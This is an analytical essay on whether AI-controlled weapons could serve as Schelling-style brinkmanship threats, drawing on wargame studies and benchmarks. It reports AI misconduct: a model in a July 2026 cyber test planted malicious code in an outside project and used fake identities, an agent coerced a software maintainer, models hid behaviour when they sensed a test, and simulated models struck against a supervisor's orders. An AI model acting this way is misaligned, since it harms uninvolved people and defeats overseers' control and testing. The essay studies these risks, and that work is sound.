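| Roughly known to both sides | Partly, from tests and past failures | Poorly | Poorly, and tests may mislead |
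| Does not respond to what either side wants | Yes | Mostly | Yes, unless someone can steer the system |

### Malfunction and machine interaction

A malfunction is closest to Schelling's lottery. No goal drives it. Forces on alert move more weapons around and leave people less time to catch mistakes, so a fault is more likely to do serious harm in a deep crisis and less likely to once they stand down. Engineers can estimate from tests and past use how often a component fails, though only roughly for rare faults and battlefield conditions.

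The analogy is weaker when a fault outlasts the crisis. If an error has put a rival's base on a list of hostile targets, ending the alert may not take the base off the list. That danger is part of the residual risk, and the rival cannot reduce it by conceding.

The danger from interacting machines rises when opposing forces move closer, because each side's moves prompt the other's, and falls when they separate. Both governments will know less about the size of this danger than about the risk of malfunction, because neither can test its software against the other's.

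A government that wants to use this danger to put pressure on a rival also faces a problem, because the danger comes from the interaction between both sides' systems and the rival controls one of them. Suppose two drone swarms face each other over a disputed island. The rival could pull its swarm back fifty kilometres and leave its troops on the island, which would reduce the danger without conceding anything. To restore the pressure, the threatening government would have to send its swarm after the retreating one, which looks much more like starting a war.

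### When the system has an aim

The system in the earlier example, which protects a fleet and might attack the rival's satellites to do so, would do best to attack when the rival is least ready. That could be at the height of the crisis, but it could also be just after the rival has conceded and taken its forces off alert. The result of a roulette wheel doesn't depend on how ready the rival is. If the risk of war were 2% while the rival stood firm and 3% after it conceded, standing firm would be worth −10 to the rival and conceding −29.7, so the threat would encourage it to stand firm.

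A crisis may also be useful to the system. Commanders who hand over authority during an alert usually mean to take it back afterwards, so a system that needs this authority to achieve its aim does better if the alert continues. It might prolong the alert by interpreting doubtful sensor readings in the most alarming way, or by reporting a rival's offer as a trick. The danger would rise as the crisis deepened, as Schelling's theory requires, but the system itself would also be deepening the crisis.

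A misaligned system may target the state that owns it. As the previous section showed, this reduces how much risk the owner is willing to create. It also weakens the pressure on the rival. Suppose the system has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and half of that danger would fall on its owner alone. The owner faces the full 2%, but the rival faces only 1%, which is no more than its critical risk. The rival may even prefer to prolong the crisis and see whether the system turns on its owner.

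Even a system with a fairly ordinary aim may keep escalating after the rival concedes to its government's demands, because escalation may still serve that aim. If the government demanded that the rival withdraw its troops from an island, the withdrawal satisfies the government, but a system protecting a fleet may still treat the rival's satellites as a danger to the ships.

The target will seldom know which of these possibilities it faces. Suppose standing firm carries a 2% risk, and the target thinks that after a concession the system will either stop completely or continue at the same risk. Conceding is better only if the target thinks the chance of stopping is above about 49.5%. Even if the owner sincerely promises that the danger will end, the target has reason to concede only if it thinks the system is at least about as likely as not to stop.

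If an AI has its own aim, the rival can also try to influence its behavior. It could feed the system false information that makes escalation look unhelpful to that aim, or try to deter the AI itself by threatening whatever it protects. If this worked, the risk would no longer be independent of what the rival wants, and the rival could reduce it without giving anything up.

### One flaw in many machines

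Schelling's black box contains a single wheel, but a modern force might contain thousands of machines running the same software. One flaw in that software could make many of them act together, so their failures may not be separate accidents.

Suppose a government sends out 100 drones, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking without orders during a crisis. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one attacks is about 1%, and the chance that ten or more do is practically zero. If the whole risk comes from a single flaw in their shared software, the chance of any attack is 1 in 10,000, but an attack would involve all 100 drones at once.

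The effect on the risk of war depends on which attacks leaders can contain. If they could prevent war 999 times out of 1,000 after an attack by one drone, but only half the time after an attack by all 100, the shared flaw would make incidents about 100 times rarer and war about five times more likely. The danger would also be harder to judge, because a shared flaw might cause no trouble for years and then affect the whole force when conditions trigger it, whereas independent faults produce small incidents that both governments can learn from.

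AI systems acting on their own goals seem especially likely to act alike. Many malfunctions depend on local conditions, such as the angle of the sun on one sensor. But copies of one system that have the same aim and receive the same reports will tend to reach the same conclusion, even when all of them are working properly.

Limiting how much of a force one AI system controls may therefore not be enough. Torges recommends such limits, but adds that commanders also need to avoid a vulnerability shared across the force. Ten systems that each control a tenth of the drones offer little protection if all ten would escalate in the same circumstances.

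Refusals can fail together as well. If a reckless order has to pass through three officers, and each independently refuses one time in five, it gets through about half the time. Three copies of one system that refuse in exactly the same fifth of cases would let the order through 80% of the time, as often as a single copy would.

### What happened in July 2026

There is now some evidence of AI systems taking harmful initiative, though none of it involves weapons. In a summary of its research from the summer of 2026, the AI company Anthropic described a case in which the maintainer of a software library rejected code from an autonomous AI agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him to coerce him into changing his mind.

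A more serious case occurred that July in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In nine of its 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

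In the worst run, the model first tried methods within the rules and failed. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the instructions had mistakenly put the intended route off limits. The model then tried to plant malicious code in a software project run by people with no connection to the test, and used fake identities to press them to accept it. When an outsider warned that the code was malicious, the model invented another person to vouch for it. The maintainers refused, and the model was still pressing them when it reached its computation limit.

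UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that AISI had made the behaviour easier by running the test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. An armed force would want stronger safeguards than AISI used that July, but a government that used its forces for brinkmanship would be removing some of those safeguards.

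To find out why the model attacked, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before it submitted the code, this time so that no action could reach the real internet. They edited the model's working notes, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four additions, the model said more than half the time, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run.

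When the researchers also added a section to the notes that said not to attack, the model continued in only three of 25 runs. This suggests that an explicit order restrained it far better than knowledge of the harm did, though not reliably. The result is fairly encouraging for a government that wants control, but less so for one that wants to convince a rival that it cannot recall its forces, unless that government also cuts the link through which such an order would arrive.

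The model's errors were not random either. Whenever it gave clearly invalid reasons for its view of the maintainer, they supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the assigned task, though they lack the training information to confirm this. In a crisis, a system that reasoned this way might interpret an ambiguous concession as a trick because that would let it continue.

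Anthropic's assessment found that the model was easier to deter before the attack than during it. According to Bot Mutiny, the company replayed the run many times without real internet access. In replays from early points, the model began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the record showed that its targets were real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

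The findings of the two investigations seem to conflict on whether information about harm mattered. AISI may have found so little effect because its replays began when the model was about to submit the code and had already settled on its plan. Another difference is that AISI edited the model's notes, while Anthropic edited its reasoning.

If military systems behaved like this, a concession might prevent an attack if offered before it began, but have little effect if offered an hour later. However, neither team tested a concession. They told the model more about its target, but the target never gave in. If the maintainers had accepted the code, the model would have had no reason to keep pressing them, though it would presumably have used the code to continue its attack on the test network.

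### Other models and hidden behaviour

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through 100 simulated scenarios, and six tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider at least once. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the others in 8% or fewer. However, GPT-6 Astra usually reasoned that the responses it received were fake. The wide range suggests that systems from different makers can share a flaw to different degrees.

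When Mythos 5 and two of the other models did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave was a practical obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that these models might attack more often when attacking is easier. The danger in brinkmanship could therefore depend both on how hard the target is pressing and on openings that neither government has noticed, such as a badly protected network.

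Newer Anthropic models behaved much better, but it isn't clear why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, or whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer models considered this far more often.

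Developers have trouble measuring this effect even in their own systems. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's figures for its later model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of audits, Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises the company for not reporting how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

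Outsiders know even less. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it did neither. A rival government would have far less access to another state's military AI, so its estimate of the danger could easily be wrong by more than the percentage point that the standard example depends on.

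A system can also mistake a real crisis for an exercise. In a separate set of incidents, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Military systems would probably spend most of their time in exercises, and one that mistook a real confrontation for an exercise would have less reason to hold back.

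### An unknown aim as a lottery

A defender of AI brinkmanship can reply that the threat doesn't require real randomness. Schelling's sources of chance included processes that people do not entirely understand. If a rival can't tell whether a system's aim will lead it to escalate, the rival faces a gamble, even if the system's software fully determines what it will do. For a single decision, a 2% risk should weigh the same whether it comes from ignorance or from the spin of a wheel.

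This reply seems right but incomplete. The risk from an AI with its own aim can still serve as a threat that leaves something to chance, provided the rival expects that giving way will reduce the danger. But as a crisis goes on, an AI with an unknown aim has different effects from a wheel that picks outcomes at random.

Suppose the target thinks there is a one in ten chance that the system is aggressive, and that an aggressive system would have a one in five chance of escalating on any given day. The risk on the first day is 2%, the same as for a wheel that triggers escalation one day in 50. After ten quiet days, the wheel's daily risk is still 2%, but the target's estimate of the system's daily risk has dropped to about 0.24%, because an aggressive system would probably have acted by then. The target therefore has less reason to give way on the eleventh day than on the first.

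The estimate falls much less if the target suspects that the system is waiting for a good moment, because ten quiet days might then mean only that no opening has appeared. The target stays afraid, but this is little use to the threatener. If the target expects the system to strike when the target is least ready, it has no reason to think that a concession will make it safe.

### Predictable machines and headstrong officers

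Some aims would be easy to predict. A system might reliably attack any warship that came within 20 kilometres of a certain island and do nothing otherwise. The danger would rise when the rival approached and fall when it left, and both sides would know where the line was. Johnson's reasoning for such devices is that a response that depends on what the adversary does, and that the adversary knows about in advance, reduces ambiguity and so may deter better.

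But a threat from a system this predictable is automatic and leaves little to chance, so the rival could safely send its ships to 21 kilometres. Johnson also warns that, once someone activates such a machine, its preprogrammed goals determine whether the crisis escalates. Hawkish aims therefore deter best when they are narrow and well understood, which is hard to achieve in a system that has to make its own judgments in a war.

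Human subordinates have their own goals too. Soviet forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba on purpose, and Schelling included headstrong allies among his ways of creating risk. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's view that people under stress, like machines, are hard to predict with much confidence. If a threat can leave something to chance because a general might disobey, it is hard to see why one could never do so because an AI system might.

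The comparison is fair, but the risk officers create is more useful as a threat. They usually want to survive, and a rival can guess from experience what might provoke them. Most will also stop fighting when their government announces a settlement, so the danger falls after a concession even if the government couldn't fully control them before it.

An AI system might be better than officers in this respect, since it has no pride and no dead friends to avenge. The AISI experiment, in which an explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs, offers some support for this. But even a small failure rate could be too high for brinkmanship. Suppose a military system ignored orders to stop as often as Mythos 5 did, in 12% of cases, and one in ten of those failures led to nuclear war. The residual risk would be 1.2%, so conceding would be worth −11.88 to the target. Standing firm at a 2%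 risk would still be worth −10, so the target would stand firm. The 12% comes from a test of software attacks and doesn't measure how often a weapon would disobey, but the calculation shows how reliable a recall order would have to be.

### What would settle the matter

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how often AI systems escalate before and after a rival concedes. Researchers could run the same simulated crisis many times, have the rival concede in half the runs, and count how often the system goes on to escalate in each half. They could also vary when the rival concedes, since the replays of the July incident suggest that a few steps might make a large difference. Wargames with AI players come closest to this so far.

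Such experiments would need many runs. If a system never escalated after a concession in 300 independent trials, researchers could be about 95% confident that the residual risk in those conditions was below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such trials. Researchers would also have to test many copies of the system acting together, because testing one copy at a time can't show whether a shared flaw would make the whole force escalate.

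The results would mean little if the system recognised the test and behaved better because of it. Researchers would need to measure how much that awareness changes its behaviour, or find evidence from real operations that the system acts the same way when it believes nobody is watching.

If a concession reliably reduced the danger by more than the target's critical risk, the threat of an AI acting on its own goals could coerce the target in much the same way as Schelling's accidents, even though the AI's actions would not be random. If the danger stayed about the same or rose after a concession, a state already in a crisis would gain little by conceding.

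## What AI models do in simulated crises

The closest thing to a test of AI brinkmanship is a tournament that Payne ran for a February 2026 study, which has the same title as the essay that imagined a Universal Schelling Machine. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, played the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. The games show how readily such models escalate and how they react to threats, but they reveal much less about what a model does after its rival gives way, because no model ever gave way.

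### Payne's tournament

The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One of the two fictional states had more nuclear weapons and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for rare minerals and fear of a first strike.

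Each turn, both sides chose one of 30 options without seeing the other's choice. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their starting positions, and the other 21 ran from a diplomatic protest up to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and population. Each side also announced what it intended to do, but could then do something else. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference in escalation, and a big enough territorial lead won the game outright.

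In 95% of games at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike, and in 76% at least one reached the level of threatening the rival's cities.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached a limited nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached threats against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
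| Games won against other models, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Games won against other models, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

These figures may overstate how often the models chose to use nuclear weapons, because they include accidents that the game imposed and because two of the options ranked above a limited strike are threats.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing, though losing models sometimes became less violent. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of all choices.

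### Threats that did not work

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent de-escalate. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at the level of nuclear signalling or above, and after 18% of actions at the level of a limited strike or above. Models also made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and 27% of them preceded a milder move.

These rates are hard to judge because Payne does not report how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. The scoring also gave the models little reason to yield. In Schelling's theory, a target gives way because disaster would be far worse than conceding. The models had read descriptions of how terrible nuclear war would be, but the game scored losing to a nuclear attack the same as surrendering. If disaster is no worse than conceding, Schelling's formula puts the critical risk at 100%, so no danger is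 high enough to justify giving way.

The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a frightened human government would yield to AI forces. They are more worrying for a crisis in which both sides rely on AI. A system that pursues a measurable goal, such as holding territory, may treat a catastrophe as no worse than any other failure to reach that goal, so a threat of catastrophe would not make it back down. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar whom TechSpot quoted on the study, similarly suggested that AI models may not understand stakes as people do.

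### What a deadline did

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about, though half of these games ended well before the deadline. GPT-5.2 reached a limited nuclear strike in 17% of the open-ended games and in all of those with a deadline. In a typical open-ended game, it went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically threatened cities or went further. Claude's average level of force barely differed between the two kinds of game.

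In the race for minerals, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It acknowledged that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited strike and won.

Payne attributes the change to the deadlines because each model behaved consistently across scenarios, but he accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. In one of those scenarios, the models were told that their government faced destruction and that "all options must be considered." Either way, Schelling's formula would predict the change for a side that expects to lose everything by holding back.

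This makes it harder to use such a system to pressure a rival. GPT-5.2's opponents came to expect restraint from it and kept expecting it for too long. Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop at an all-out conventional effort just before GPT-5.2 launched a campaign of nuclear strikes. A government could likewise watch a rival's AI forces behave calmly through weeks of a standoff and learn little about how they would behave on the last day. Demands on a rival often come with a deadline, as Khrushchev's did over Berlin, and the deadline itself could make the rival's AI escalate.

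### Accidents read as intent

Payne built accidental escalation into the game. When a side's action reached the level of nuclear signalling, the game had a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the model's own estimate of how likely a miscalculation was. The affected side learned that the escalation was an accident, but its rival saw only the action. At 10% per action, a side that takes ten such actions has about a 65% chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games.

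A critical post on LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents could only make things worse. A side's action led to all-out nuclear war three times, two of them by accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and several limited strikes in the other, and the game raised both to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of the scenario about a feared first strike.

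Those two cases are poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do, as the post rightly says, but they are among the study's most useful results on brinkmanship. GPT-5.2 had gone far down Schelling's slope while trying to stop short of the edge, and it accidentally went over. As his theory requires, the danger began when a side made nuclear moves and disappeared if that side returned to conventional ones.

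Even so, the danger of accidental escalation did not help any of the models bargain. Payne's prompts invited them to consider telling the rival about an accident, but none did. Some instead looked for an advantage in it. GPT-5.2 wrote that one of its own accidents had opened a "madman" window, because the rival might now think it unpredictable. The rivals interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression, a mistake Jervis also found in human leaders. They had little information to judge by, but real governments may not have much more. Schelling's argument requires the target to look for ways to reduce the risk of escalation, but a target that mistakes an accident for a decision will try to work out what the other side wants instead.

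### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Researchers have to repeat the same question to see how much a model would vary if the same crisis happened again. A tournament in which each pair of models meets in a series of different scenarios can't show this. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) repeated its questions to eight American and Chinese models. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the danger turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

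In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. There was no correct answer. The main measure was how often a model picked either nuclear option, which ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

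The country a model advised affected its answers more than the wording of the scenario did. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased that share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and about four each for GPT and GLM, with no significant effect on the other five models. Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may be sensible, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use.

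Nuclear use is rare in the benchmark and almost universal in Payne's games partly because the benchmark's rate is per decision and Payne's is per game. An average game in the tournament involved about 31 decisions. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of games would include at least one. At 10%, 96% would. According to the LessWrong post, the most aggressive model in the tournament chose a limited strike or something higher in at most 11% of its actions. So the models were more violent in Payne's games than in the benchmark, but the length of the games accounts for much of the difference. The risk would accumulate in the same way in a real crisis if leaders let an AI system make one decision after another.

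### Hawks and lotteries

A model can be dangerous because it is hawkish or because it responds inconsistently to the same situation, and the two have different effects on a rival. Suppose two systems each choose a nuclear option 20% of the time across 100 situations. The first always does so in the same 20 situations and never in the rest, while the second has a 20% chance of doing so in every situation. A rival that understood the first system could avoid the 20 dangerous situations and act freely in the other 80. With the second, the rival would face the same risk in every situation however well it understood the system, so only the second leaves something to chance in Schelling's sense.

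The benchmark suggests that real models are a mixture. The table shows how often all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed and how often they included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear option.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
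| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

DeepSeek's behavior was the closest to a lottery. It was one of the two most hawkish models, but 78% of its nuclear answers came on prompts where it also gave a non-nuclear answer at least once. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

Five answers are too few to measure the risks that matter most in a nuclear crisis. If a model would order a strike in 2% of runs, there is only about a 10% chance that five runs will include a strike. A model that looks perfectly consistent in the benchmark could therefore pose twice the risk needed to make the target in the standard example back down.

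The owner can also reduce the variation by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), a small model from the French company Mistral played eight countries over 14 simulated days, with ten runs at each setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33 and narrowed the range of scores from about 1 to 12 to about 1 to 5. Jensen and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so their figures may overstate how much a carefully configured system would vary.

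Brinkmanship requires the chance of escalation to fall when the rival complies. A benchmark of single questions can't test this. Payne's game could have, but no model conceded. Gemini came closest to using unpredictability as a strategy. It acted as it had announced only half the time, compared with nearly three-quarters for the other two models, and described its reputation for being unpredictable as "a tool, not just a trait." It won a third of its games, the fewest of the three, but this is weak evidence against the strategy because its opponents had so little to lose from a nuclear war.

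### What has changed since 2024

In the first well-known study of this kind, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight fictional countries in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), a policy brief on the results, reports that all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario altered the models' behavior.

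Newer models are more coherent. Those in Payne's tournament kept track of their rivals' reputations, built up their own and explained their moves in terms Schelling would recognise. They also don't always escalate far. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. But the August 2026 benchmark still shows the instability that worried researchers in 2024.

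*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including some of OpenAI's early reasoning models. The models took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and stronger reasoning did not reduce this behavior. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. Those strikes come closer to an AI acting on its own initiative than anything in Payne's games, where the models had full authority and so had no order to disobey.

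### Can a game say anything about weapons?

Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that games between language models produce evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. This is a good reason not to use these games to predict what a president would do, but it is less of a problem here because this section is about how the models behave.

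One proposed explanation for why models escalate is that they learn from published writing. The classic books on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's, are mostly about threats and resolve. To deter adversaries, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. A model trained on this material may have learned to imitate the nuclear strategists portrayed in it. If so, training it on different texts could make it more or less hawkish.

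The models were playing assigned roles. Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as cunning, unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, and some of Gemini's statements about its own unpredictability repeat that description. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, and that different models behaved very differently under the same briefing. The briefing therefore did not determine the outcome, though we don't know how the models would have acted without it.

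The models also wrote as though they knew it was a game. GPT-5.2 justified one nuclear campaign partly by saying that it was losing on "the only victory metric (territory)", a phrase that wouldn't fit a real war. A model that believed the cities were real might be more careful, but in the July 2026 incident a model kept attacking real people while finding reasons to treat them as simulated.

Elbaum and Panter object on more practical grounds that a few words can change the result. When they added an instruction of fewer than 50 words to consider de-escalation before acting, the average escalation score fell by 57%, and nuclear actions, already rare, disappeared. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. However, they tested only one small model and did not measure whether the simulated countries still achieved their aims with the instruction. A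 government that wanted to win a confrontation might remove it.

The greatest difficulty in applying these results to real crises is that a chatbot picking options from a list is very different from software that controls weapons. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from a British defence think tank that builds on Payne's work, finds that such abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation, and uses more concrete ones. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, a summary of the tournament, concedes that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." He answers that models are starting to advise human strategists and will soon take part in combat decisions at lower levels of violence, where the same tendencies would matter.

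Military training could make a model more or less likely to escalate. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained because OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of its answers, though he cannot confirm this from outside the company. In Rivera's study, the model that escalated most was the only one without that kind of training. A military that wanted a system to fight would have to weaken some of the reluctance that developers build into public chatbots, and might replace it with strict rules of engagement.

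Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as its users have configured it, with its own instructions, documents and tools. The government that owns the system can run such tests, but its rival usually can't and will have to guess from public models, which may behave quite differently.

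## Whether weapon autonomy can be turned up and down to set the risk

A government can use testing to estimate how likely its AI forces are to escalate in one configuration. For brinkmanship, it must also be able to raise the danger gradually while its rival holds out, then lower it when the rival gives way. The obvious way to do this is to change how autonomous the weapons are.

Some weapons already let their crews turn autonomy on and off. US Navy ships carry a gun called the Phalanx as a last defence against missiles. Leys (2018) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* that a crew can set it to find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, because they could lose the ship while waiting for a sailor's approval.

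### What a government could adjust

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines the main levels of weapon autonomy. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, so a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Other writers say the human is in the loop with a semi-autonomous weapon, on the loop with a supervised one, and out of the loop with an autonomous weapon that no one supervises.

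A government could also change where its forces operate, what they may attack, how many there are, and what they do when they lose contact.

| What the government changes | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | A person approves each attack | A person can only veto attacks, or has no role |
| Area and time | A small zone for an hour | A whole sea for a week |
| Target list | Ships that an operator has picked out | Any warship of a certain type |
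| Number of units | Ten drones | A thousand drones |
| Lost communications | Stop and return | Carry on |

The human role is probably the hardest of these to adjust finely. Suppose a system picks a wrong target once every 100 hours. If a person must approve each attack and catches 99 mistakes in 100, a wrong attack gets through about once in 10,000 hours. If the person has only a few seconds to veto an attack and catches half the mistakes, one gets through every 200 hours, and with no human check, one gets through every 100 hours. Replacing approval with a veto therefore makes wrong attacks 50 times as frequent, while removing the veto only doubles their frequency.

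A state can change the area, time and number of weapons in smaller steps. Doubling the number of drones roughly doubles the chance of an unauthorised attack if they fail independently, but may hardly change it if the danger comes from a flaw they all share. The target list has a sharp break between particular ships and a type of ship. Under the directive, a particular flotilla counts as a specific target group but a type of ship does not, so a weapon that may attack any ship of a certain type is choosing its own targets.

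The rule for lost communications would give the rival some control over the danger. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must break it off or get further input from an operator. If a government told its drones to carry on instead, the rival would increase the danger whenever it jammed their radio links. That could work quite well as a threat against jamming, because the danger would fall again when the jamming stopped, provided the links still worked.

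These controls do not work like a single dial. Leys reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, objects to ranking weapons by how much control people have over them. A machine may control some parts of a mission and not others, and which parts it controls may change during the mission. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds that the software directing many weapons can itself select targets and decide when to strike. Changing a setting in that software could alter the behaviour of a whole force at once.

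### Alert levels as a precedent

Governments have long adjusted the readiness of their nuclear forces in steps. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*, the Pentagon devised its Defense Condition (DEFCON) system in 1959 to raise alert levels in a systematic, coordinated way. The scale runs from DEFCON 5 in normal times to DEFCON 1 when nuclear war is imminent.

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that he might send troops to enforce a ceasefire. American officials responded by raising the alert level of their forces worldwide to DEFCON 3. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they aimed to discourage the Soviet Union from joining the war directly. Soviet troops did not intervene, and the United States began to lower the alert within days.

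The alert looks like the kind of control that brinkmanship needs, since American leaders raised it quickly and lowered it once the crisis eased. But Soviet leaders may never have intended to send troops, so it's hard to know whether the alert changed their minds. Nor could anyone say how much it had raised the chance of war, because an alert level specifies what crews should do and has no probability attached. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, found that 99.5% of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert at the time. Such missiles are kept ready to launch in normal times too, so the alert probably made little difference to them.

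The same alert level can also mean different things. The United States went to DEFCON 3 in 1960 because the defence secretary thought it prudent after Khrushchev walked out of a summit. It did so again in 2001 to protect military bases after the September 11 attacks. The records in the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021) show that American leaders put forces on alert almost routinely from 1948 into the 1970s. A rival that had seen many such alerts would have trouble judging how serious the next one was.

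Alerts are also difficult to control, which is the subject of *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (Sagan, 1985). A leader who orders an alert may not know everything that people in a large organisation will do to carry it out. Even so, people still decide whether to fire during an alert. Turning up autonomy removes some of those people, so governments' ability to raise and lower alerts is only weak evidence that they could do the same with autonomy.

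### Powell's two models of risk

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's picture of two climbers on a slope into mathematical models. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell, 1988), two states bargain, and neither knows how resolute the other is. On its turn, each state either quits or chooses how much risk to add, and the crisis ends when one side quits or disaster strikes. Powell developed the approach in his 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*.

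In such a contest, a state can use small steps to find its rival's limit without passing its own. For example, a government might tolerate a risk of 2% and think its rival's limit is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. If it creates a risk slightly above 1%, a rival with the 1% limit will quit. If the rival stays in, the government learns that only a risk above 3% would work, so it should quit. A government whose forces had only two settings, one safe and one carrying a 5% risk, could not test its rival's limit this way.

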